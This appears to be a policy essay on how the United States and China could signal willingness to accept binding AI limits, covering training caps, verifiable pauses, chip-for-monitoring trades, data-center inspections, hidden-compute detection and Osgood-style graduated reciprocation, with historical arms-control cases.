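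China's legislature could pass such a cap quickly, but the Party leadership could set it aside just as quickly. Beijing would make the law more convincing by obeying the cap for a year before Washington had to respond. The cap's level would also matter, because a country that is behind loses nothing by accepting a cap it won't reach. In the United States, companies might support a national cap because it would cancel stricter state laws, and the cap would then be weaker evidence of concern about AI.

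A government that paused alone would immediately lose progress. If the American lead is eight months, a three-month American pause would reduce it to five, while a Chinese pause of the same length would increase it to 11. Because Beijing wants to catch up, a Chinese pause would be better evidence of its willingness to accept binding limits than support for a joint cap would be. Beijing could also order a pause faster than Washington, which might need new legal powers to stop private companies.

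But pauses are easy to fake. Companies often wait for new chips or buildings between large training runs, and a government could announce a pause for those months. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests was easier to verify than a pause in AI training would be, and the Reagan administration still dismissed it. A government could make a halt in training visible by letting inspectors confirm that chips were switched off. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reserves this measure for cases where other checks give too little assurance.

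Reporting a damaging incident would be a sunk cost, but a small one if the rival was about to learn of the failure. In the United States, journalists or employees might expose the failure anyway, so an official report would sometimes show only that the government disclosed it before they did. Beijing controls its media more tightly, which makes a voluntary report from China more surprising. That control also makes it easier for China to admit one failure while concealing others. Neither government could withdraw a report once it was made, but reporting one failure would not oblige it to report the next.

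Neither government can yet ratify an AI treaty with inspections, because none exists. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve such a treaty, which would show support beyond the president's own party and ease fears that the next president would abandon it. Because that threshold is high, a failure to ratify would be weak evidence that the president who signed the treaty was unwilling to be bound by it. A vote in China's legislature would reveal little beyond the Party leadership's decision. For both countries, most of the burden would come from the inspections. A government unwilling to accept limits might still ratify if it expected to hide its forbidden work, or if the terms hurt its rival more.

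The last act is a trade. Washington would sell China more or better chips, and Beijing would let monitors see how buyers used them. Baker and colleagues think such checks could replace some sweeping export bans. The sale would show that the United States was willing to give up part of its lead, but not that it would accept limits on itself. An American government opposed to such limits might still want the revenue and a look inside Chinese data centers. A Chinese government unwilling to accept limits could also agree to the trade, then run commercial services on the American chips and train models secretly on domestic ones.

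Monitoring the traded chips does not always require a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video checks as a cheaper follow-up to inspections, but warns that AI could replace the camera's picture with a convincing fake.

China could expel the monitors the day after the chips arrived, but Washington could not easily take the chips back, so it would be safer delivering them in small batches. The chips could also stay in a third country while Chinese companies used them remotely. Patell and Guest suggest a similar form of escrow for American chips, which the host country could seize if the United States broke its word. Washington could also make monitoring a condition of the licenses that its November 2026 rule on rented computing power requires.

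### Inspecting a single site

Suppose a government opens a data center to inspectors. The site holds 50,000 chips, each about as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and draws roughly 50 megawatts. Inspectors would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the owner's records. They would then watch the entrances so nobody could add or remove machines unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes joint monitoring of entrances as feasible within two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot be continuous.

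Inspectors would need to measure what chips are doing as well as count them, because a chip that answers customers' questions looks just like one that is training a new model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector was given examples only of permitted work, which here meant idling and running a finished model. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds.

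A large site would be much harder to monitor than one chip running a small model. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before investigating.

The operator could also sabotage the detector when inspectors set it up. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one form of disguised training entirely, and its behavior during permitted work did not reveal the problem. Inspectors would need to control the chips while they made those recordings, and later test the detector with training of their own. Even that might not be enough, because the sabotaged detector still caught undisguised training.

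The visit would expose secrets that have nothing to do with compliance. Inspectors would learn how the owner connects the chips, how much of the time it uses them, and when large training runs start and stop. A spy among the inspectors could draw a floor plan for saboteurs or identify employees to recruit. The most valuable secret would probably be the weights of an unreleased model, which a thief could copy onto a few portable drives. Inspectors would not need to see the weights, but every visitor and new device inside the building would make theft a little easier.

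An inspection that found no violations would reveal little about the rest of the country. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can find most data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips they count worldwide, perhaps a million have no traceable owner, enough to fill 20 sites like the one under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The government might therefore have moved any forbidden work elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

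Suppose a rival starts with a 30% estimate that a government is willing to accept binding limits, and that 50% of willing governments and 30% of unwilling ones would offer to open a site of their own choosing to inspection. The offer should raise the rival's estimate to 42%. If 95% of the willing governments that made the offer and 80% of the unwilling ones would pass the inspection, a clean result should raise the estimate only to 46%.

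The rival would learn more by choosing the site itself, at short notice, from a complete list of large data centers than by making a longer visit to a site the government had picked. Fewer governments would agree to this, whether or not they were willing to accept binding limits. If 40% of willing governments and 10% of unwilling ones agreed, agreement alone would raise the rival's estimate of the probability that the government was willing from 30% to 63%. An unwilling government could leave its secret site off the list, but it would risk a satellite or defector exposing the omission.

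### When inspection reveals too much

Monitoring that is thorough enough to catch cheating may also make the monitored country easier to attack or outcompete. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, the two states will not reach an agreement, even though both would gain from one.

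A simplified version of their calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret project costs 1, has a 10% chance of success in a given period and would be worth 150 if it worked. Cheating is then worth 14 on average. If obeying the agreement brings a reward of 20, deterring a potential cheat requires at least a 70% chance of losing that reward. Success would reveal the project, which accounts for 10 of the 70 percentage points. To provide the other 60, inspectors must detect two-thirds of the projects that have not yet succeeded. If a state can safely admit only enough inspectors to detect half of them, no agreement is possible.

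Refusing inspections is ambiguous evidence of bad faith. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors anyway, because the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also protected Saddam, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A government that turned away AI inspectors could similarly be protecting secrets unrelated to a forbidden project.

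Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on continuous monitoring of one Soviet missile factory. A sensor there showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit these changes with making the INF Treaty acceptable to both sides.

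Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on the link between a data center and the outside world that would record a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that passed through. If inspectors later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could visit only randomly chosen racks, to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. Both ideas would expose less than giving foreign inspectors free access to a building, but the first is still only a design.

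Negotiators on AI also face a problem that the missile negotiators did not. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) points out that states want to curb the military uses of a technology without losing its civilian ones. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They could not agree on aircraft, partly because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. A large data center is nearly as easy to find as a battleship, but telling from outside whether its work is military can be even harder than it was with an aircraft factory.

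A neutral inspection agency might help by reporting only whether a country had complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations honestly and to keep out the other's spies. Chinese officials would have doubts because US spies worked on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s, and US officials would have similar doubts about an agency based in Shanghai.

### Exploitation, reversal and hidden chips

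A rival may also exploit restraint. The American think tank NIPP (2026) doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical, and argues that Washington usually keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support, since the United States stayed in it for years after accusing Russia of a violation. In an earlier case, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 on the basis of a promise, without a treaty. In September 1961 Moscow abruptly began a large series of tests it had prepared in secret.

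These cases are a good reason to avoid large concessions that a government cannot quickly withdraw, but a weaker argument against small ones. If the United States opened one data center for a month and China cheated, Washington would lose some secrets but no computing power. It could also limit the damage by announcing in advance how long its restraint would last and what would end it. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online defense and foreign policy magazine, finds that rivals have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones. A hostile relationship alone is therefore no reason to expect failure.

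The danger that a later government will reverse course is harder to remove. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ratification had not prevented this. The best defense may be to rely on each act only for as long as it is likely to last. A rival has to predict much less to rely on a two-year cap with frequent inspections than to rely on a permanent promise.

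In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a leadership transition or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to limit their arms. Adversaries that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose agreements with light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. The United States and China seem closer to the second group, so a new leader in either country might be more likely to agree to thorough inspections than to another loosely worded pledge.

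Hidden computing power would weaken any cap, whoever was in office. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a secret site with 10,000 of them would reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, and one with 100,000 would reach it in about 29 days. Better algorithms will also let developers achieve more with the same number of operations, so smaller sites will become dangerous.

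Inspectors could make hidden sites less useful by tracking new chips from the factory. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of them. If every new chip went to a monitored site, a secret stockpile would gradually become outdated. China's growing domestic production makes this harder, because foreigners would have to monitor Chinese factories too. Baker and colleagues would add interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers, none of which requires new technology. These methods could expose a large secret site because any of its builders, engineers or suppliers might talk.

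### Starting with steps small enough to lose

A government can make a meaningful concession without risking ruin. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a state announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite its rival to respond in kind. The state would keep enough military strength to protect itself throughout and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocated. Osgood also thought it should keep making small concessions for a while even if the rival did not respond, because a suspicious rival might dismiss the first one as a trick.

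President Kennedy tried something similar on June 10, 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union reprinted his speech, and on August 5 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests. The United States gave up little by making the announcement, since it had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the year before and went on testing underground. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both leaders other reasons to compromise. But Kennedy's offer was easy to check and would have been easy to withdraw, so he could make it first without much risk.

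Kydd's test is whether a concession requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would accept and an exploitative one would not. The test can also apply to a series of steps as a whole. Suppose a full agreement is worth 30 to a willing government, while an unwilling one could gain 50 by joining and then cheating. Over all the steps before the agreement, the willing government must lose less than 30 and the unwilling one more than 50. If the willing government loses 4 at each step and the unwilling one loses 12, they lose 20 and 60 over five steps, so only the willing government has reason to complete them. A single act with the same total losses would separate them equally well, but the willing government would risk 20 before seeing any response, instead of 4.

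The example assumes that the unwilling government gains nothing from the individual steps. If each step also brought it better chips or useful secrets from its rival, faking all five might become worthwhile. Early exchanges should therefore give each side evidence about the other but little technology.

Washington could begin by opening one commercial data center to Chinese inspectors for 30 days, and Beijing could respond by opening one of its own to American inspectors. Each could then choose a site to inspect from the other's list. If those visits went well, both could declare their largest AI training runs and let inspectors check samples. A short pause that both sides could verify might come next, followed by a temporary cap. Either government could make the first move, and either could stop if the other did not respond.

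MacCarthy and Schonander would move more slowly, considering red lines only after regular exchanges of information had restored some trust. Their approach is safer for both governments, but an unwilling one could take part for years while giving up almost nothing. Osgood's approach requires a small sacrifice much sooner, so it is more likely to expose an unwilling partner but also more likely to break down.

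If the final step, a cap on training, is worth far more than everything before it, an unwilling government has good reason to behave well until the cap begins and then cheat. The two governments could reduce that temptation by introducing the cap in stages, starting with a few months and a small number of sites, and extending it only while inspections continued.
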